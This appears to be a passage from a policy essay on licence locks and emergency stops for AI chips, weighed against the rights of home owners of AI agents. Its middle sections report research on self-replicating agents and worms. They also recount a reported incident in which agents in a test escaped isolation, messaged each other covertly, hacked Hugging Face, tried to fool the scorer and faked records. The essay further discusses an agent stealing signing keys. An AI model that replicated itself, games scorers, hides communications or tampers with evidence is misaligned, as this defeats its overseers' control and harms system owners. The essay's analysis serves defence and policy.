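A licence server would make exemptions easy from the first day. The key holder could keep renewing licences for every hospital, bank and ministry on a list, and refuse only cards registered to private addresses. This would avoid most of the economic damage that makes governments hesitate to order a shutdown. Fear of that damage would protect people who own cards at home least, because cutting them off would do the least harm to the economy.

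### When the internet outage outlasts the licence

An internet shutdown could also halt home agents without anyone intending it. If cards renew their licences online, an agent would stop working once its card had been offline long enough for the licence to expire.

How long an agent could keep running during a shutdown depends on whether its licence covers a period of time or an amount of work. If the licence expired after one calendar day, the agent would stop in nearly 30% of the shutdowns in the Internet Society's records. If it covered an amount of work, as in Petrie's designs, each of Marta's "one-day" licences would last her agent about 13 days. Three would get her through more than 95% of recorded shutdowns, and Iran's 87-day shutdown would take seven.

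That assumes the power stays on, since a card with the embedded lock loses its allowance in a power cut. If power cuts came at random and averaged one a month, the chance of getting through 87 days without one would be

*e*<sup>−87/30</sup> = 5.5%.

A backup battery would cover short power cuts, but war tends to bring long ones. Spare licences on Marta's disk would help only with the firmware version of the control.

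The location of the licence server matters too. During the longer shutdown of 2026, Iranians could still reach their domestic network, so a server inside the country could have kept issuing renewals. A server abroad would have needed the government's approval. The government might well have allowed it, since the foreign services it permitted in late January included ChatGPT and GitHub. But the government would then have decided which home machines could run, even without holding any key.

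*Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that shutdowns with no planned end are increasing each year, and that 75 of those in the 2025 count continued into 2026. Any stock of licences would run out if a shutdown never ended.

A self-hosted agent is most valuable during an internet shutdown, when rented agents on foreign servers are out of reach. It can still translate a leaflet, explain how to treat a burn or find a phone number in old mail. With an unlocked card, Marta could use hers for as long as she had electricity.

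## An emergency stop for rogue self-hosted agents

Marta's agent can outlast a shutdown because nobody outside her house can switch it off. That would be a serious problem if an agent were doing harm. The worst case is a rogue self-hosted agent, which runs on hardware that no supplier controls, copies itself and resists removal. Marta's agent isn't rogue, since it doesn't copy itself or resist her. But a criminal could release a rogue agent on purpose, or one might start spreading on its own, and no company could close its account. The risk of a rogue agent is probably the strongest argument for a lock in every home card.

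### Agents that copy themselves

Early tests of self-replication gave the AI access to the machine it was to copy itself onto. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) defines self-replication as creating, without human help, a separate running copy with the same functions on a device the system can already use. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters had done this in 70% of attempts.

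Air and colleagues, from the safety group Palisade Research, made the agents break into a server first. One prompt told an agent to hack the server, steal its login details and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had to copy an open-weight model because they have no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, the model Gerganov used at home, copied itself in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time.

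Long chains of copies were much less reliable. A larger Qwen model made the first copy in 19% of attempts, the second in 9% and the third in 6%. With one attempt at each copy, it would complete all three in about one in a thousand runs, though a real agent could try again.

The targets were also easy, since each had a single simple flaw and no further defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach and hack, but they didn't test this. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* calls the result "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is malware that spreads by itself). Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, is more worried. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as saying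 that the world is rapidly nearing the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

A team from Toronto and Cambridge has since built such a worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, a mix of Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The team had given these machines flaws that are common in real company networks. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, and the longest chain ended in a copy seven generations removed from the original. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

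The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices sent their queries to that machine. Because the worm ran its own model, no supplier could refuse its requests or close its account.

Each of these studies tested whether an AI could spread when people told it to. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which saw the success rate in its self-replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no AI attempt to replicate spontaneously.

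### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest thing to a real case began inside a supplier, OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examines how they did it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

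About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Many were looking for a way to fool the test's automatic scorer. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 took part in the attack. Some gave up their chance of completing their own task to run an experiment for the others. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries.

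This is strong evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale and tamper with evidence without being told to. It is much weaker evidence about home machines, because the agents ran in OpenAI's own test environment. The attack faded after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it could have ended every run without a lock in any chip. But by its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

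An earlier METR assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, looked at "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust.

None of the studies here followed an agent spreading between homes. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B ran on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, although a compressed version fits on a good gaming card. A home server behind an ordinary router is harder to reach from outside than a public web server, but an agent that reads email gives an attacker another way in.

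### RAND's last resorts

If a rogue agent spread around the world, governments would have few good ways to stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone. Vermeer considers them only for the most extreme emergency, in which an AI threatens the survival of the government or of humanity.

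**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics. Each pulse would be strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching 10% of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then the chips might survive, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. The detonations might also destroy the power grid, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of a war.

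**A global internet shutdown** would slow the agent's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. The largest networks could withdraw their routes, as Egypt's did in 2011, but most of them are probably outside the United States. The US government has more influence over the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers are based in the United States. If the servers were shut down, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. None of these measures would delete any copies, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

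The remaining option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue agent needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the agent's copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options but describes them as highly speculative. A hunter might need as much freedom as the agent it was chasing, and people could lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be computing power, because defenders could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue agent would have to steal what it used.

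Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and leaves "alternative hardware-based options" for future work. A chip-level stop looks attractive by comparison because it needs no warheads, works on offline chips, and stops the agent's computation as well as its communications. Petrie considers a similar emergency, in which an AI company discovers that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can make biological weapons.

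### Using the stop

Suppose a rogue agent is spreading in a world where many AI chips need a new licence every seven days. These chips provide 60% of the world's AI computing power, and 60% of the agent's copies run on them. The number of copies doubles every two days.

Before anyone can stop a rogue agent, someone has to notice it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. If the agent's copies doubled every two days, one copy would become 32 in that time.

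Then governments have to work out what they are dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this problem that RAND ran four times in 2025. Participants, who included current and former officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Participants wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help with containment if the attacker was a rogue agent. They couldn't do both, so they put a high priority on identifying the attacker. A key holder would also need to know who the attacker was, because withholding licences would do little against human hackers who don't need AI chips.

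The key holder must also decide which chips to stop. Participants rated the government's ability to shut down selected machines as poor. They wanted to know which machines were dangerous, and some thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built in. Two of the four groups discussed the security and civil rights problems with such switches.

Under Petrie's design, a licence request wouldn't reveal whether a rogue agent was using the chip. Marta's server could be hosting a copy without her knowledge, and her ordinary licence renewals would keep it running. Unless investigators knew which machines were infected, the key holder would have to refuse everyone's requests to stop the agent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed an all-or-nothing pause of this kind for industrial AI hardware.

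Say that identifying the agent and deciding what to do take three days. The key holder then stops signing and waits. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the week, half of the covered chips stop within three and a half days and the last one after seven. The other 40% of the world's AI computing power keeps running. If nothing slowed the agent during that week, the number of copies would grow by a factor of

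2<sup>7/2</sup> ≈ 11.3.

Over the whole 20 days, one copy would become about 1,000. The stop would leave at most 40% of them, or about 400.

With one-day licences, the agent would grow only 1.4-fold during the wait, but every long internet outage would also halt home agents. With 30-day licences, it would grow more than 30,000-fold, if it could find that many machines. Petrie's licences allow a set amount of work, so an agent that used each chip at a quarter of its capacity could make a seven-day allowance last 28 days.

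**The doubling time is an assumption**, but tests give some idea of whether it is reasonable. Guan and colleagues' worm spread on a small network full of known flaws. If it grew from one copy to about 21, the number of copies doubled every 1.6 days on average. In Palisade's tests, each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, but the agent didn't have to search for targets. Nobody knows how fast such an agent would spread on the real internet.

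### How much time a stop would buy

Stopping a share *c* of the copies sets an agent back by the time it needs to regrow them. If it doubles every two days, that is

2 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 / (1 − *c*)) days.

| Share of copies stopped | Growth undone |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15 hours |
| 60% | 2.6 days |
| 90% | 6.6 days |
| 99% | 13 days |

A stop that removed 60% of the copies would therefore undo less growth than occurred while the key holder waited for licences to expire. An agent that planned ahead could lose even less by favouring chips without locks, which would stay in use for years. If only 20% of its copies were on covered chips, the stop would set it back by 15 hours.

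These figures understate the benefit in one way, because the agent would also have fewer machines to infect. If it searched at random and 60% of the machines it could have used were off, it would make new copies 40% as fast, so each doubling would take five days instead of two. A stop could also disable some copies on machines without an AI chip. In Guan and colleagues' design, those copies depend on a GPU elsewhere and would be useless until they found another one.

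Halting a chip doesn't erase the agent's files, so a copy could start again as soon as the chip got a new licence. To prevent this, owners would have to clean their machines before licence renewals resumed. They could do this while the chip was halted, but many wouldn't know they needed to.

### When the stop does harm

A false alarm would be expensive. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *e* the share of the harm that a stop would prevent, *H* the harm if nobody acted, and *C* the cost of the stop itself. Using the stop is worthwhile only if

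*q* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose the chance of a real outbreak in any year is 1%, and the chance of an equally convincing false alarm is 10%. Then about one alarm in 11 is real. If the stop would prevent a fifth of the harm, *H* has to be at least 55 times *C*. If stopping the chips cost $10 billion, the threatened harm would have to exceed $550 billion. NotPetya, one of the most destructive worms so far, caused just over $10 billion of damage in 2017. If investigators could raise the chance that an alarm was real to one half, the threshold would fall to $100 billion.

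The July break-in shows how an emergency stop could be used by mistake. Someone watching hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face on 11 July might reasonably have feared that they were spreading across the internet. Refusing licences worldwide would have shut down a great many harmless machines, even though OpenAI could end the problem on its own servers.

The key holder could reduce the harm by continuing to renew licences for hospitals, banks and power companies, but the agent could keep running on any of their machines it had already infected. Hospitals aren't reliably secure. WannaCry, another 2017 worm, disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

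A general stop would also hurt the defenders. A hunter AI's main advantage is its access to data centres, and data-centre chips would probably be the first to have locks. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, some participants wanted AI to help defend against attacks like this. The key holder would need to exempt the defenders' chips and make sure the rogue agent wasn't on them.

The most alarming possibility is that the agent gets into the signing system. METR reports that by 13 July the OpenAI agents had administrator access to the software store they had been using for messages, so this isn't far-fetched. With the private keys, an agent could sign licences for its own copies while everyone else's chips stopped. An agent running on unlocked chips wouldn't need licences and might instead destroy the keys, which would disable every locked chip, including the defenders'. Petrie's proposals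 to require several signers and keep distant backups would make both attacks harder, but the attacks are possible only because the chips have a lock that depends on the keys.

### What a lock on home cards would add

If all data-centre chips had locks and home cards had none, an emergency stop could still reach nearly all of the computing power useful for advancing AI, by Kokotajlo's estimate. A rogue agent would lose the machines that could run a very large model quickly or train a better one. Small copies could survive in homes, and someone would have to find and delete them one at a time.

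In a data centre, however, the operator can usually cut the power, and Vermeer prefers such local action when investigators know where an agent is running. A lock would help most when the operator refuses to cooperate or when nobody knows which machines are infected. Infected home machines would often be hard to identify, so a lock on home cards would have some real value in the last stage of a clean-up. But owners would have to accept an override for as long as they kept their cards, and copies of the agent would remain on unlocked machines.

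### Narrower tools

Cloud companies can switch off a rented machine within minutes without affecting anyone else. The four machines in Palisade's demonstration belonged to three commercial providers, which together could have shut down the whole chain. But they would have had to notice it first, and the machines were in four countries. Palisade calls this a jurisdictional nightmare, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

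An agent that rents its computers needs money and an account, and a bank or a cloud company can freeze either. UK AISI tests whether agents can get past the identity checks that protect such accounts. In one task, the agent has to produce a selfie and a matching photo of a fake ID. But freezing accounts doesn't stop an agent that runs on hacked machines, because it isn't paying for them.

Patching works on any machine, with or without a lock. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw that had been patched months earlier. An AI worm is harder to stop with patches, because it can look for another flaw when one is closed and might exploit a new one within days of the flaw being made public. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and fix flaws before an attacker does. They also recommend dividing networks into isolated parts, so that one infected machine can't reach all the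 others.

Moving a model also makes an agent easier to detect than an ordinary worm. The larger Qwen model's files totaled about 119 GB, which would take at least 16 minutes to send over a gigabit connection. Experts told Live Science that such transfers would look suspicious on a monitored company network. They would stand out less at an AI company, where people move models every day. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the infected machine, so a download site could block some copies by refusing those requests.

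Patching and isolation have a big advantage over a stop because they can slow an agent from its first day, before anyone has noticed it. Suppose they halved its growth rate, so that it doubled every four days instead of every two. After 20 days, one copy would have become 32 instead of about 1,000. A stop on day 20 would have to shut down 97% of the copies to do as well. Neither measure requires a key holder, so Marta could install patches without giving anyone power over her card.

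### The July 2026 bill

American lawmakers have proposed an emergency stop for AI models instead of chips. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, so lawyers could argue over whether the bill would cover even that incident.

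The cost threshold would probably exclude the models that most people run at home. If Meta trained Muse Glimmer on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the training took about 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That would cost about $8 million on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed and rented for $2 an hour. But Alexander puts the training cost of the largest recent open-weight models at more than $100 million, so the threshold might cover Muse Spark Open, which a rich owner can run on two Mac Studios.

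Even then, a shutdown order to the developer wouldn't stop the copies in people's homes, however large the fine. The government would need to order each owner to shut theirs down, or get a chipmaker to stop the machines.

The bill could still affect owners indirectly. A developer that feared fines for copies it couldn't shut down might stop publishing its largest models, or release them only in an encrypted form that runs on approved chips.

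## Designs that limit the key holder

A government could have an emergency stop without giving a key holder the power to halt any machine for any reason. Designers have suggested several ways to limit that power, but most also make the stop slower or less precise.

### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, describes a lock designed on the assumption that its key holder can't be trusted. His first choice for controlling AI is ordinary liability law. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to impose a "soft pause" that cuts available computing power worldwide by 90% to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for dangerous AI.

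Under one scheme, an industrial-scale AI chip would run only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer hardware would have no such lock.

Each of Petrie's licences responds to a nonce from one security block, so a key holder can refuse a particular card. Buterin's three bodies would instead issue signatures that work on every chip, in effect a public notice that chips may run this week. Anyone could copy the notice, so if Marta owned such a chip, she could get the file from a friend. The signers could withhold it from her only by withholding it from everyone.

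The key holders might still secretly give the signatures to a favoured user, such as an army, while everyone else's chips stopped. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The army's chips could then run only if everyone's could. To run chips while everyone else's were stopped, the army would need ones without the lock, which Buterin hopes random inspections would catch.

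Petrie's idea of using different keys for different batches of chips would weaken this protection. If each batch went to a different country, the signers could halt the chips in one country by not signing for that batch.

Because every covered chip uses the same signature file, the signers can't cut off a single rogue agent, just as they can't cut off a single dissident. An agent on a hijacked data-centre machine could download the file like everyone else, so the signers would have to stop every covered chip, including those in hospitals. Even then, copies on home machines would keep running. The soft pause therefore suits a general danger from AI that needs enormous computing power, but it would be a terrible way to deal with a worm on a few thousand servers.

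A nonce proves that a licence is new, so a chip without nonces would need a clock that its owner can't turn back. Buterin doesn't specify one. If the chip just accepted any week later than the last one it had used, a smuggler could store it for a year and then run it for another year on old signatures. One advantage of omitting nonces is that an owner could reuse the current week's file after a power cut, whereas a card with Petrie's blocks would need new licences.

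ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) covers Buterin's reply to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed pausing the construction of large AI data centres. In line with the main idea of his earlier proposal, Buterin thought it more effective to prepare the ability to cut 90% to 99% of computing power at a critical moment. He also wanted to treat very large clusters differently from consumer hardware.

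Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticises plans in which a few AI companies gain a lead and then decide what is safe for everyone. He borrows a distinction from Scott Alexander's older essays between "asymmetric weapons" such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. By that test, a server that can refuse one person's licence is a symmetric weapon, since it stops a dissident as easily as a criminal. A halt for everyone is harder to abuse because whoever orders it also loses the use of their own chips.

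EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises Buterin's alternative as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Marta would probably prefer this to Plan A, which would end the release of new open-weight models.

### The quorum trap

A quorum is the number of key holders who have to sign. They can each sign separately, or split one key into shares and sign jointly. Splitting keys is established practice. *Native DVT for Ethereum staking* describes groups of machines on the Ethereum network that share a key and work correctly as long as more than two thirds of them are honest, although the setup is complicated.

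Petrie and colleagues mention licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder, because a thief needs more keys. But chips with a dead man's switch stop when signatures are missing. If *m* of *n* holders must sign, then

*n* − *m* + 1

refusals are enough to halt the chips. If all of them must sign, any one of them can halt everything.

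Suppose there are five holders, and in some crisis each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If all five must sign, the chance of a halt is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%.

If three must sign, the chips stop only when at least three holders refuse, and the chance is

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.9%.

The last column of the table assumes that a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each key.

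| Signatures needed | Refusals that halt the chips | Chance of a halt | Chance a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |

Adding holders reduces both risks. With nine holders and five signatures needed, each falls to about 0.09%, but five holders would then have to agree before anyone could stop a real rogue AI.

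Under the same assumptions, Buterin's three-of-three rule would halt chips 27% of the time, and Plan A's two-of-two rule for the United States and China would halt them 19% of the time. Both make halting easy because their designers worry more about failing to stop dangerous AI than about stopping chips unnecessarily.

Buterin's unanimity rule would also make a pause hard to end. One body could start a pause alone, but all three would have to sign to end it, and any of them could demand concessions first.

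A majority rule reduces wrongful halts but makes the chips somewhat less likely to stop in a real emergency. Suppose each of five holders has an 80% chance of recognising the danger and refusing to sign. The chips almost certainly stop if one refusal is enough, and stop 94% of the time if three are needed. That reduction in safety seems reasonable, since the majority rule cuts wrongful halts from 41% to 0.9%.

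These figures depend on the holders deciding independently. If three of the five are allies who always act together, a three-of-five rule halts the chips 10% of the time, because they are in effect one holder.

Requiring only one signature, from any government, would best protect someone like Marta from a refusal. If her own government refused her a licence, she could apply to another. But a secret AI project could do the same, and it would need only one careless or corrupt government to sign.

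### Exemptions and time limits

Buterin can exempt consumer hardware because he aims to cut 90% to 99% of computing power rather than all of it. Kokotajlo estimates that nearly all the relevant computing power is in large data centres. An exemption protects owners better if it is built into the hardware, because nobody can add licence circuits to a card that lacks them. Someone can remove an exemption that is only a setting in firmware or on a licence server.

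Buterin also argues that having to go online every week for a signature would be so annoying that people would resist extending the scheme to consumer hardware. This seems too optimistic, because a program could fetch the signature automatically and most owners would never notice.

He accepts that the scheme is a stopgap, since anything possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. If prices kept falling 30% and training efficiency kept tripling each year, the same money would buy about 1,450 times as much training after five years, but a laptop would still be far behind a cluster of 100,000 data-centre GPUs. His five-year estimate may therefore be too short for the largest training runs, though it is more plausible for running a finished model. Either way, exempting small machines would become riskier over time.

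**Long licences** would give owners time to respond to a refusal. Suppose a licence lasts 90 days and Marta can renew it halfway through. If the key holder refuses, she has 45 days to go to court or find another machine. But if everyone renewed halfway through, no chip would stop during the first 45 days of an emergency. One compromise would be weekly licences for large clusters and yearly ones for small machines, so that an emergency stop would still work quickly on most of the world's AI computing power.

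**An expiry date** could keep a temporary power from becoming permanent. In Petrie and colleagues' scheme, a device whose rules expire could either stop working or fall back on the permanent baseline. Only falling back on the baseline limits the key holder, because a device that stops working makes its owner more dependent on getting new rules.

Buterin wants a pause of one or two years, but his signature scheme doesn't end it after that time. A further rule could let a chip run freely once it has gone two years without signatures. Smugglers could wait out the two years, but by then the same money would buy twice as much computing elsewhere.

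A chip might also unlock permanently after ten years. This would help people who buy old data-centre chips for home use, and it would reduce safety only slightly, since new chips would by then offer about 35 times as much computing for the same price. Both kinds of expiry would need a clock that the owner can't move forward.

### Inspection and public logs

Petrie and colleagues want their FlexHEG device to be fully open source so that rival states can check it. Outsiders could then confirm, for instance, that nobody can remotely trigger the mechanism that destroys the chip. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping that mechanism separate from the guarantee processor for this reason. Publishing the design would also help attackers find flaws, but Blaze found one in the Clipper Chip despite its secrecy.

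Owners also need to know that the chips they buy match the published design. Petrie's plan to image a sample of finished chips would help detect widespread changes, but it would probably miss changes aimed at a few people, such as dissidents. If a maker had altered 1% of its chips, inspecting 300 at random would find at least one altered chip 95% of the time. If it had altered only ten chips in a million, the same inspection would find one only 0.3% of the time.

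A public log of the key holder's decisions would make individual refusals easier to notice. Web browsers already rely on similar logs, and Chrome has required new website certificates to appear in public logs since 2018. But a chip log would also have to record refusals, which is harder. Petrie and colleagues point out that it is more difficult to prove that no licence was issued than to prove that one was, because the licence itself is proof.

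The law could require the key holder to publish a signed order in a public log for every refusal. Marta's entry could use a code that only she recognises, so the log wouldn't become a list of owners. If her card stopped without an entry, she would have evidence that the key holder had broken the rules. But the log wouldn't restart her card. Governments would also surely ask to keep some orders secret, sometimes with good reason, since a criminal or a rogue agent could read the log too. Publishing each order after 30 days would avoid most of that problem, but Marta's agent might be off for a month before she had anything to show a court.

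### The owner's own key

If Marta held the key to her own card, she could use it as an emergency stop. She would keep the key on her phone and sign a new licence each morning. If someone hijacked her agent, she could refuse to sign, and the card would stop even if the hijacker controlled the server. She could also split the key with her sister in case she lost the phone.

The state would then have no central way to shut agents down. If a rogue agent spread to a million homes, a million owners would have to notice and stop signing. Some would be away, and criminals would deliberately keep signing.

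Petrie and colleagues describe a middle course called a binding commitment. An owner commits a device to certain rules for a fixed time, can't cancel, and can prove to others that the commitment exists. Marta might commit her card for a year to never joining a large training cluster. Rival companies or states could make matching commitments for one portion of their chips at a time, so that neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. The commitments would be voluntary unless banks and shops refused to deal with machines without them.

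Buterin's liability proposals would need no key. One would make owners liable if an AI took over their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe. This would give Marta a strong reason to install security updates, but she could never pay for a catastrophe, and the threat of a lawsuit might lead her to rent an agent instead of hosting her own. The rule would work better for cloud companies, which have money and security staff.

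### If a later government drops the safeguards

An objection to all these designs is that a government could promise the safeguards, get the locks into chips, and drop the safeguards later. This is a serious problem for safeguards that exist only in law or on a server, because a new government could, without changing the chips, repeal the exemption for homes, shorten licences from a year to a day and stop publishing refusals.

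Such a change is much quicker if the hardware is already in place. A government starting without locks would need years to get them into wide use, and opponents could use that time to win an election or a court case. If people's cards already had the lock, opponents might have only until the next renewal.

Safeguards built into a chip's circuits are harder to remove. Petrie's design fixes the public keys in the wiring, and a maker could fix the number of signatures, the use of one signature for all chips, and the expiry date in the same way. The key holder couldn't change any of these on chips already sold, but nobody could correct them if they proved too weak. A new law could also require a different lock in the next generation of chips, and the protected chips would gradually wear out.

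The safeguards might also be missing at the start. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says in a footnote that Plan A's cryptographic controls may not be ready in time, in which case data centres could use "cruder kill switches" until they are. A government in a hurry would probably install the switches first and work on limits for the key holder afterwards.

Leaving the lock out of home cards is the most durable safeguard. A firmware lock is the worst choice because one update could remove all its safeguards. In data-centre chips, a majority quorum and a single signature for all chips seem worth building into the circuits, since they would preserve the ability to stop all the chips while making it hard to target one person.

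The table compares the safeguards, starting with a licence that has none of them.

| Design | Can it single out one machine? | Speed in an emergency | Resistance to abuse | Effect on a home agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate licence for each chip, one key holder | Yes | Usually days | Very low | One refusal stops it |
| One weekly signature for all chips | No, unless keys differ by batch | Up to a week | High, since the signers' own chips stop too | None if home cards are exempt |
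| Majority quorum | Yes, if each chip has its own licence | Slower, because several holders must agree | Good, unless the holders are allies | Wrongful halts are much rarer |
| No lock in home cards | Not in homes | No stop in homes | High for existing cards | Stays independent |
| 90-day licences, renewed halfway | Yes | At least 45 days | Moderate | Owner has time to appeal or move it |
| Lock that expires | Yes, until it expires | Unchanged until then | Good against permanent control | Old data-centre chips become safe to buy |
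| Open design and inspection | Unchanged | Unchanged | Good against mass tampering, poor against targeted tampering | Owner knows what the lock can do |
| Public log of refusals | Yes, but the refusal goes on record | Unchanged | Moderate, and depends on the courts | Owner has evidence for an appeal |
| Key held by the owner | Only the owner can stop it | No central stop | Very high | Owner keeps control and gains protection from theft |
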